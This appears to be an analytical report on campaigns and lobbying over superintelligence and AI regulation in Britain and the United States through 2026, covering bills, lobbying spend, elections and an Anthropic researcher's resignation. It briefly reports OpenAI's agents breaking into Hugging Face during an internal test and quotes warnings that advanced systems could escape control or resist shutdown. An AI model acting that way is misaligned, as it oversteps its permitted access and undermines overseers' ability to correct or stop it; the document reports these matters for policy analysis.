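ControlAI mainly briefs backbenchers, meaning MPs and peers who aren't in the government, while AI companies concentrate on ministers. From official disclosures for October 2024 to December 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings related to AI with companies and other supporters of the industry, compared with about one for ControlAI.

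They counted 314 such meetings, about five a week, at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which leads on AI policy. None were with ControlAI. Industry voices outnumbered all others there by 8.7 to 1, and Google and its subsidiary DeepMind alone had 37 meetings, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry.

These figures cover who got meetings, but not what was discussed. Many of the meetings may have had nothing to do with superintelligence, since a technology minister has good reasons to meet Google about data centres, jobs or hospital software. The disclosures also leave out meetings with special advisers and ordinary MPs, so it is unclear how often companies met the same backbenchers as ControlAI. But several MPs and staffers told García Martínez that technology firms often lobby them about AI's benefits.

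Still, the imbalance is a serious problem for ControlAI's strategy. A British government with a majority controls most of the Commons' time and can usually defeat a bill it dislikes. Backbenchers can question ministers, force debates and embarrass the government, but they can rarely pass laws without its help. ControlAI can reasonably answer that a small group has to take the meetings it can get, and that ministers notice when dozens of colleagues raise the same issue. It has also briefed the Prime Minister's office.

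### Debates, an amendment and a bill

ControlAI's supporters soon began to speak in Parliament. In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, one peer urged the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence "poses an extinction threat to humanity" (reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2026). He also wanted Britain to prevent its development at home and champion an international ban. Saying this himself in a debate was a much stronger act than signing ControlAI's statement. But he had been interested in the subject since his twenties, so the campaign may have given him an occasion to speak without changing his views.

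Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, opened a debate on an international moratorium. According to the record on Parallel Parliament, he thanked ControlAI for its support, which is better evidence of the campaign's influence than the timing alone.

ControlAI's supporters raised superintelligence in Parliament several times, but ministers committed to little in reply. In a written answer of 12 November 2025, republished on Parallel Parliament, a minister acknowledged "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but said that the possibility "must be taken seriously". Another minister gave an answer in the same words three weeks later, so this looks like a standard paragraph. When peers raised the subject again on 26 January, a minister declined to speculate about legislation in future sessions, according to proceedings republished by Westminster Brief.

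The first legislative proposal came on 18 March. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, worked with the group on NC12 ("new clause 12"), an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as one likely to cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or severe harm to human life. It would also require the minister to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* points out that this could be the first time any law defined superintelligence.

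The Commons hadn't considered NC12 by early May. On 30 November, when the bill had still not become law, the Prime Minister's Office published a list of the bill's main measures, which didn't include a shutdown power.

Sobel's next proposal, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, went much further. He introduced it on 8 September, and ControlAI had drafted it. According to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, an article from the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, the bill would ban the development of superintelligence and enforce the ban through new criminal offences, punishable by large fines or imprisonment. The ban would cover systems that could seriously damage British security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. The bill would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

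That definition depends on what a system can do, so a regulator might not know that a company had broken the law until the dangerous system existed. The bill tries to address this by also having the government monitor and restrict precursors to superintelligence. The bill's effect would depend largely on which precursors it restricted, and companies would probably fight hardest over that.

Sobel presented the bill as a matter of sovereignty. He compared superintelligence to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and told MPs that "we need to take back control", a phrase familiar from the campaign to leave the European Union. ControlAI had insisted on the word "extinction" in its statement, but its bill defines the danger in terms of national security, which ministers already accept as a reason to act.

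On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill and to seek an international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. I find this letter more impressive than the 125 signatures, because its signatories asked for a particular law that the government had already rejected. Still, about a quarter of the 93 people at Westminster who had signed the earlier statement by May did not sign the letter, even if all its signatories came from that group.

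Supporters don't all want the same thing. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer prominent in the campaign, told Fortune that success would mean formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails, and serious investment in Britain's own AI. She may mean specialised AI, which would make the two aims compatible. But a minister could easily make the investment and postpone the guardrails.

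### What the government did

The government had refused to support the bill before Sobel presented it. It said that a ban was not the "right approach", but it was exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). It also had a poor record on its older promise of binding rules. An MP complained in PoliticsHome that DSIT had never held the consultation that the technology secretary had promised, more than a year earlier, to launch "shortly". In July 2026 a minister told the Lords about a forthcoming bill on regulation for growth (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

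Private members' bills like Sobel's, which come from individual legislators rather than the government, rarely become law. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher ten minutes to propose a bill but doesn't guarantee further time. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that legislators often introduce such bills to raise awareness. Sobel's bill had some success at this, since it produced press coverage and a public letter.

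MPs almost certainly didn't debate Sobel's bill on 13 November, the day it was scheduled. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) shows several other private members' bills at the top of that day's list, and bills lower down usually run out of time. On 18 November, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a forthcoming debate led by a Plaid Cymru MP as the first of its kind in the Commons.

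At the end of November Burnham changed his tone sharply, telling a committee of senior MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" because AI might soon improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plans for a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for the G20. The compact would rest on four principles, including human control over AI and independent checks on developers, but it would not ban superintelligence.

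ControlAI's supporters had asked Burnham in September to use the G20 presidency for an international agreement, and in November he said that he would, but he had other reasons. He based his warning that AI could outpace human control on a letter from the AI Security Institute and on conversations with the heads of AI companies. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier. A cyberattack that apparently used AI had also just forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he found it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in prominence since he took office in July.

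The institute's letter probably did more than the backbenchers' letter to change what Burnham said. It came from the government's own experts, who can test the most advanced models. In that way it resembles the briefings from neutral staff that seemed to work better than a lobbyist's in the American experiments. ControlAI may still have helped by making MPs familiar with the subject before the prime minister raised it, much as the experts behind the Nunn-Lugar programme had done their work before a crisis made senators want it. But Burnham left out the ban, the central part of ControlAI's plan.

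The campaign has a great deal of stated support in Parliament, but for now it can take at most a small share of the credit for the prime minister's change of tone. The government's papers might one day show whether anyone in Burnham's office cited the September letter when drafting the G20 plan.

### Canada and the United States

ControlAI has begun using the same method abroad. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, a faster rate than in Britain. lgonza and the co-author credit those meetings with several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* also attributes the hearings to its work and announces plans for every other G7 country.

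In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees briefed 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 congressional offices, over about nine months. These figures are hard to compare with the British ones because the British briefings nearly always included the politician, whereas most of the American ones included only staff. Briefing only staff is not necessarily a weakness, since congressional aides do much of the work on bills.

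On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced an American bill to ban superintelligence permanently. ControlAI had said that it was working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, but the bill may not be a result of its work, because Sanders had met Yudkowsky and Soares in February and had been calling for international action since the spring. The bill faces "long odds" in a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

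## Washington: fellows, briefings, and money on both sides

ControlAI had to email British legislators who had never heard of it, but in Washington, donors worried about AI had already put knowledgeable people on legislators' own staff. Technology companies responded with lobbyists, and by 2026 groups on both sides were spending tens of millions of dollars on elections.

### Fellows, think tanks and testimony

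Congress is short of staff who understand technology, but a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of temporary staff, known as fellows, in Congress and federal agencies. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* investigated one such nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. Open Philanthropy was close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money. Many of the movement's members think advanced AI could end human life.

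Chuck Schumer relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal wanted the government to license companies that build advanced AI, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows were at the Defense Department, the State Department and two congressional committees with a lot of influence over AI policy.

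Open Philanthropy also funded think tanks that Washington relied on for technical advice. It had given CSET $97 million in two grants, and in the spring of 2023 it gave RAND $15.5 million. Luke Muehlhauser, who had asked in 2013 whether elites would handle AI well, was by then Open Philanthropy's senior programme officer for AI governance and policy and sat on Anthropic's board.

In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher who had worked in the Biden White House, wrote a proposal for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. That September he testified about existential risk to a Senate panel. Senator Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". This was an unusually vivid statement of support, and Politico took it as a sign that the warnings were having an effect. But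 Romney seems to have been frightened already, so his remark is weak evidence that the hearing changed his beliefs.

### What the critics objected to

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would lead lawmakers to neglect bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress might pay attention to AI only once and waste the opportunity on "speculative science fiction". Lennard (2026) made the same complaint in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, after the warnings of September 2026.

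Congress didn't do much about either kind of harm. Schumer's working group published a report in 2024 that recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but little followed, according to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). The senators in that group were the ones with Horizon fellows, so the network's excellent access had, at most, helped produce a report. A bipartisan bill on children's safety online also stalled repeatedly, and fear of superintelligence can't explain that. Congress's long reluctance to regulate technology companies seems to explain these failures better than distraction does. The critics could still be right that the network changed which dangers senators discussed.

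Critics also suspected the donors' motives. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Raji argued that a licensing system would entrench a few rich companies, because only they could cope with it. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest.

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic while sparing smaller ones. Moskovitz promised to give any return on his Anthropic investment to philanthropy. The companies that were supposed to benefit also disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked Congress to require licences, while Jack Clark of Anthropic said they looked "like picking winners".

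The economist Robin Hanson gave a less cynical explanation in Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. He said many effective altruists think "fewer players who are more carefully watched is safer", so they don't much mind if the industry becomes concentrated. If he is right, a rule could protect the leading companies even if everyone who proposed it was sincere. Legislators would then learn more by working out how a bill would affect small firms than by asking who paid its supporters.

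David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the fellowship pursued no particular policy, didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term risks and didn't steer them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy wrote in a 2022 document that the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity. Even without such screening, a programme can end up with many people who share its funder's worries, because they are the most likely to apply.

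I think disclosure was the critics' strongest point. In the experiment with veterans' bills, a legislature's own staffer seemed to persuade legislators more than an advocate who gave them the same information. A fellow benefits from the trust legislators place in staff, but a donor with views on the subject pays the fellow's salary. Horizon listed its fellows on its website, so the arrangement wasn't secret, and senators' offices replied that the senators made their own decisions. But a senator reading a fellow's memo may not remember who funds the fellow.

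A senator in 2023 could hear about catastrophic risk from a fellow in the office, a witness from RAND and another from CSET, and take them for three independent opinions, even though Open Philanthropy had funded all three institutions. RAND and CSET said that donors didn't influence their conclusions. That may well be true, but a donor doesn't need to influence researchers if it funds people who already agree with it. The third warning should therefore have persuaded the senator much less than the first. Senators should be just as careful about trade associations that share corporate members.

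The network had worked well under the previous administration, but its link with effective altruism became a political liability in President Trump's second term. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* shows that conservatives were also attacking Horizon by the start of that term. In September 2026 the Defense Department posted a graphic that promised "Americanism, not effective altruism", according to Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026).

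Some people in the movement thought it had been too attached to insiders. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA* cited the campaigner Holly Elmore's claim that many of the movement's institutions wouldn't fund public advocacy for a pause because they could lose influence.

### The companies respond, and Ted Lieu changes his tone

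By 2024, Politico reported that the other side had the advantage. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta. It also included the chipmaker Nvidia, smaller AI companies, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They presented AI as a business opportunity more than an existential danger, and argued that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. IBM and Meta could easily have afforded to comply with such rules, so their opposition is some evidence against the idea that safety rules benefit big companies in general.

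Politico claimed the campaign had already led important lawmakers to tone down their warnings. Its example was Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California who had said in 2023 that advanced AI left him "freaked out".

The timing fits, but Lieu's job had also changed. He had become co-chair of a bipartisan House task force on AI with 24 members, and having to agree on a text with Republicans gave him a good reason to sound less alarmed. He may also have calmed down because a year had passed and nothing terrible had happened. Showing that the lobbyists changed his mind would require evidence of what they told him and what he had been planning to do before he met them.

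If they did persuade him, it didn't last. On 23 July 2026 Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu warned that the most capable systems could escape control and might "even resist human intervention", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*. That is at least as alarming as anything he was quoted as saying in 2023. But the lobbyists may have gained two years, which is valuable to a company that wants to avoid regulation.

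According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers any AI system that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and earned the company selling it at least $500 million the year before. The company would have to report dangerous incidents within 15 days and be able to shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security could order the company to slow or stop the system, and defying an emergency order could bring fines of $20 million a day.

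Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The sponsors had probably started earlier and used the incident to get attention, since two days is very little time to draft a bill, find a co-sponsor from the other party and win the backing of several advocacy groups, including ControlAI. Nunn's allies similarly had a plan ready when the Soviet Union began to collapse.

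However, the bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast points out that it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to outside customers, but the attack began in an internal test with an unreleased model. California's AI safety law didn't apply either, because the incident took place in an "evaluation phase", according to Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington*. An off switch also helps only while the company controls the computers running the system. Advocates who expect a superintelligence to escape or prevent its own shutdown would therefore see the bill as a small first step.

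In November, House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post. He wanted Congress to pass his bill before the new members arrived in January, but on 26 November it was still in committee. Advocates now have an ally among the people who will set the House's agenda, though he was worried about AI before most advocates met him.

### What members of Congress did not know

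In September 2026 Nate Soares met with one member of Congress in Washington, and others kept joining them. About six came through, he told Intelligencer, "frantically asking a bunch of questions" such as "How much time do we have?" and "What do we do?" The blogger thezvi quotes this account in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* and adds that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* convinced Representative Greg Casar of existential risk.

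These stories show that some members of Congress still lacked basic information three years after the Senate's forums on AI, so not everyone there had already heard the argument and rejected it. The stories don't show how many members were in this position. Members who meet with Soares are probably more curious than those who don't. Their questions may also reflect alarm more than ignorance, since many experts couldn't say how much time there is. And because Soares gives briefings, he has a reason to notice people who need one.

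Industry lobbyists describe the same demand, although they want different laws. Craig Albright of the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, said that demand in Washington for education about AI had "shot through the roof" (Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026)). ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reports that lawmakers rely on lobbyists' expertise because universities, think tanks and nonprofits struggle to keep up with the technology. Members probably do want to be taught, since people with opposite aims agree that they do. Because lobbyists also teach them, a member who misses an advocate's briefing may well hear about AI from a company first.

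If thezvi is right about Casar's conversion, it is a better example of changed belief than most. Casar and Bernie Sanders later announced the bill to ban superintelligence, which is consistent with that account. The book that persuaded him was a bestseller aimed at the general public, so it is hard to say whether to credit elite or mass outreach.

### How much the companies spend on lobbying

More than a quarter of all federal lobbyists now work on AI, according to Tanglis and O'Grady's *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power* (2026) puts AI lobbying in 2025 at a record $130 million and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both spent more in the first quarter of 2026 than ever before. Anthropic spent $490,000 on outside lobbying firms alone in that quarter, and OpenAI spent $330,000, according to Mehlman Consulting.

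These totals don't measure opposition to safety rules. American disclosure forms list the subjects a client lobbied on and its total spending, but don't divide that spending by subject, so any figure for AI is partly an estimate. Many of the lobbyists work on farm software or banking. Anthropic, which supports stricter rules, was also fighting the Trump administration's attempt to designate it a national security threat, and had hired six outside firms since late 2025.

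Even so, the hundred or so AI safety advocates in CeSIA's estimate can't match the companies' presence. The industry can also benefit from its larger presence without defeating a bill. California and New York both passed AI safety laws in 2025, but opponents such as Leading the Future, a political group backed by technology investors, won lower penalties and narrower liability for the companies, according to Hindustan Times.

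### Two networks fight an election

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It wants light federal regulation of AI. Its main opponent, Public First, wants stricter rules and has received money from Anthropic and from Dario Amodei personally. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives figures for both networks in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, in which Democrats won control of Congress.

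| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41, with two races undecided |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

Leading the Future's success rate is less impressive than it looks, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. It lost most of its riskier bets, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, which relays a report by WIRED. The largest was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. The Republican senator Darline Graham lost there despite at least $4.1 million from the network. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, put the figure at $4.8 million. Public First's record is also hard to interpret, because Democrats did well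 almost everywhere. Its winners include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado.

Bores's race is more informative because it was a Democratic primary, so the national swing to the Democrats didn't decide it. Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, lost in June. Public First spent nearly twice as much to help him as Leading the Future spent to defeat him, though people usually describe him as a victim of industry money. Other groups and local issues may have mattered too, but the race is poor evidence that the side with more money wins.

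Leading the Future hoped that defeating Bores would make other politicians more cautious. But OpenAI employees objected so strongly that the company's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a second donation of $25 million. In October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again.

The money didn't reliably buy agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the network's donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said that AI "could also destroy our kids". Early in the campaign, the network's advertisements mostly didn't mention AI, according to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026), so candidates could benefit from them without promising voters anything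 about AI.

Public First's spending also raises the question critics asked about Open Philanthropy in 2023, because an AI company is now one of the main funders of the campaign for stricter AI rules. Amodei may sincerely want these rules, as he says, but Anthropic's funding will make it easier for opponents to describe any resulting law as the company's attempt to hold back its rivals.

### What voters were voting against

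Voters opposed data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% said they were a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Yet Mills also reports that Brent Buchanan of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%.

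The polls probably asked different questions. NBC asked how much data centres mattered, and people can call any number of issues a major factor. Buchanan's answer appears to come from a question that made people choose between AI and other issues, which makes it a better measure of salience. But such a question can understate an issue that affects people through another one. Someone who blames a data centre for an expensive electricity bill might well choose "the cost of living".

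People were much clearer about what they wanted. Buchanan also asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, and respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. A legislator can conclude that few people will choose a candidate because of AI, but that most won't mind if the government regulates it.

Extinction doesn't seem to have been the main reason for the backlash against data centres. In an August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% opposed having a data centre in their community. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity or water, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry (Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026)). Some of the 13% may have had extinction in mind. More people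 worried about water and the local environment than about bills, although the backlash is usually attributed to power bills and jobs.

However, a question about a nearby building invites answers about local concerns, and the survey took place before the September warnings. According to figures from the pollster David Shor, quoted by thezvi, AI rose as much in importance to voters in one week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic as in the whole previous year, but it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. In the same data, 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 80% said the same about AI causing widespread job losses. Most voters therefore agree that AI could be dangerous when a pollster asks, but few seem to vote on it.

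Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said voters weren't angry about any one thing AI had done but felt the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control". A campaigner could connect that feeling with superintelligence fairly honestly. Jon Ossoff did something like this in his victory speech in Georgia, saying that technology tycoons were building bunkers while warning that their product risked human extinction. He won easily, so the subject evidently didn't ruin his chances, but he might have won by as much without it.

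### What the election changes for advocates

The midterms gave legislators a reason to act on AI but didn't settle what they should do. A town that refuses a data centre isn't calling for a treaty, and the company can build elsewhere. New members could satisfy most of these voters with rules on water, electricity and tax breaks, none of which would make a superintelligent system safer. Someone still has to use briefings and staff to persuade members that an AI bill should deal with loss of control, and to help them write one that covers unreleased models.

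The election may already have affected one bill. The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The original version would also have stopped states from adding their own requirements in several areas. On 19 November, 16 days after the vote, Trahan published an outline that would keep state laws stricter than the federal one. She may have been planning this anyway, but her party had just won a majority and needed fewer concessions from Republicans.

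Even when the public is angry, the main obstacle is that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump, who calls warnings about AI a "hoax", can veto whatever passes. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Opponents need to stop a bill at only one stage, which helps companies that already have access to members of both parties.

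Advocates therefore still need Republicans, and the election may have made them harder to recruit. Democrats attacked Republican candidates over data centres, and some will want to keep AI as their own issue. But 52% of Republicans in the August survey also opposed a data centre in their community. Brad Carson, Public First's co-founder, thinks a bipartisan law may require compromises on how easily the government can shut down a model and on whether the law should cover only existential risks or also subjects such as children's use of chatbots.

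## A researcher resigns: the warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, eight weeks before the midterms, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He was 27, had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and was unknown in Washington. Within three days dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action on AI. By early December Congress had not passed a law to restrain AI companies.

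### From one post to Congress

Coxon wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone before the decade is out. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a self-improving superintelligence. He thought their safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure on them, though Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he didn't call it fake. Researchers see the danger but carry on because they expect a rival to go faster if they stop. Coxon didn't think private companies should make that choice alone.

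Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity to leave Anthropic* reports that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared what would happen as the pressure grew. He rejects the word "whistleblower" because, in his view, he only said in public what AI researchers tell one another in private, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

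Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, wrote that extinction could come "in the next few years". Coxon's most quoted sentence was about what AI developers believe, so these replies were direct evidence for it, though much weaker evidence that the developers are right.

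Politicians reacted almost immediately. On 9 September Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on AI. The same day Representative Ro Khanna called for a new federal regulator, and Senator Chris Van Hollen called for urgent talks with China. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said on television, "This is scary stuff." Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes all four reactions. By the end of the week Coxon's post had more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, though a view on X doesn't mean that someone read the whole post.

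On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that when Congress returned from recess two days later, Chuck Schumer demanded a classified briefing on advanced AI for every senator.

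### What each warning cost

Coxon's resignation was one of several warnings from people with inside knowledge, and they paid very different prices.

| Warning | Cost to the person giving it | Type of signal |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", July | Some risk at work, shared with the other signatories | Low cost |
| Coxon's resignation, 8 September | His job, his salary and his future Anthropic shares | High sunk cost |
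| Hubinger's reply, 9 September | Some risk to his position at Anthropic | Low to moderate cost |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | Little at first, more if Anthropic keeps its promises | Mostly cheap talk, partly tied hands |
| Geoffrey Hinton's closed briefing | His time | Cheap talk, from someone who had already left Google |

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, first reported that Coxon had given up equity. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. He would have qualified in early November, about two weeks before Anthropic sold stock to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Other researchers who quit over safety had typically waited until their shares vested, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

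Coxon argued that he had nothing to gain from boosting Anthropic's valuation, which was true. However, he kept his shares in OpenAI, and he hasn't said how many he has. A cynic who thinks talk of doom sells AI could reply that it sells OpenAI's products too. But if governments do what Coxon wants, OpenAI will probably be worth less, and so will his shares.

At Stanford University on 9 November, a professor asked him why he didn't give up what he called "blood money". "I like money, bro," Coxon answered. After a few days of ridicule he promised to donate the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Outsiders should not count the money as donated until he has given it. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he also wasn't sure he had been right to leave, because he might have done more good by staying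 to work on safety. That doubt concerns how best to reduce the danger and isn't evidence of whether he believes in it.

Hubinger kept his job, so he gave up much less. He did take a risk by announcing, weeks before his employer sold shares, that the company had no plan for controlling superintelligence. But Amodei later said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, so the risk may have been small. Many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", as Axios puts it. It would have been a strange advertisement, because although boasting about a product's power may attract customers, admitting that nobody knows how to make a future version safe gives them a reason to hesitate.

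That admission is also more useful to an informed outsider than the 10% figure, which is a personal estimate, because Hubinger leads the work he was describing and can see how far it has got. But an outsider who expects superintelligence to take another fifty years can believe him and still not worry much.

Employees who sign a letter keep their jobs, and a company finds it harder to punish a group than one person. Signing "Pacing the Frontier" was therefore weaker evidence of an employee's sincerity than resigning would have been. But a letter can show how widespread the worry is, because readers can compare the number of signatories with the size of the workforce.

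In his essay, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, so Anthropic would lose little ground if its rivals complied. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, saw this as a request to let the biggest companies form a cartel. They also suspected that the companies wanted a slowdown because they were burning through so much money. Altman had just said that OpenAI would not go public that year, "given everything happening with safety". Delaying a public offering is a bigger sacrifice than agreeing with an essay, but a company that expected a poor price would also delay.

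Anthropic did promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. This promise is more credible than the rest of the essay because outsiders can check whether Anthropic keeps it. But Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a bolsa lo empujó a renunciar* (2026) reports that, in the company's presentation to investors that autumn, a co-founder said gains in training efficiency could speed up further as AI systems began to improve themselves. Someone can expect this acceleration and still sincerely want every company to slow down together, but the people who bought Anthropic's shares in November were investing in a company that expected to go faster.

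Hinton risked little by giving a closed briefing, because he had already said publicly that the chance of extinction was 10–20%. In private he at least had no crowd to impress, but his listeners couldn't tell how seriously their absent colleagues would take him.

None of these warnings gave outsiders much they could check. Coxon came closest in November, when he said a chart in Anthropic's investor presentation had been an important factor in his resignation. He read it as showing that training was becoming more efficient at an ever faster rate. But the vertical axis has no numbers and, according to a footnote, the positions of the points are illustrative. Omar Khattab of MIT thought the footnote made the chart meaningless, while a former Anthropic employee called the footnote standard legal wording. Coxon said he wished he could discuss the absolute figures but would not break his confidentiality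 agreement. An informed outsider might learn more about the danger from those figures than from the fact that Coxon lost his shares.

### Changed minds and changed words

A politician who called AI frightening that week may have thought so for years, or may have been copying colleagues. There would be better evidence of changed belief if a politician reversed an earlier position or accepted some political damage to take a new one. Few of those who reacted did either.

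Bernie Sanders and Ted Lieu were already campaigning, and Schumer had asked his guests in 2023 for their "p(doom)". Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had co-sponsored Lieu's bill for an off switch, repeated that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent lawmaking, roughly his position in July.

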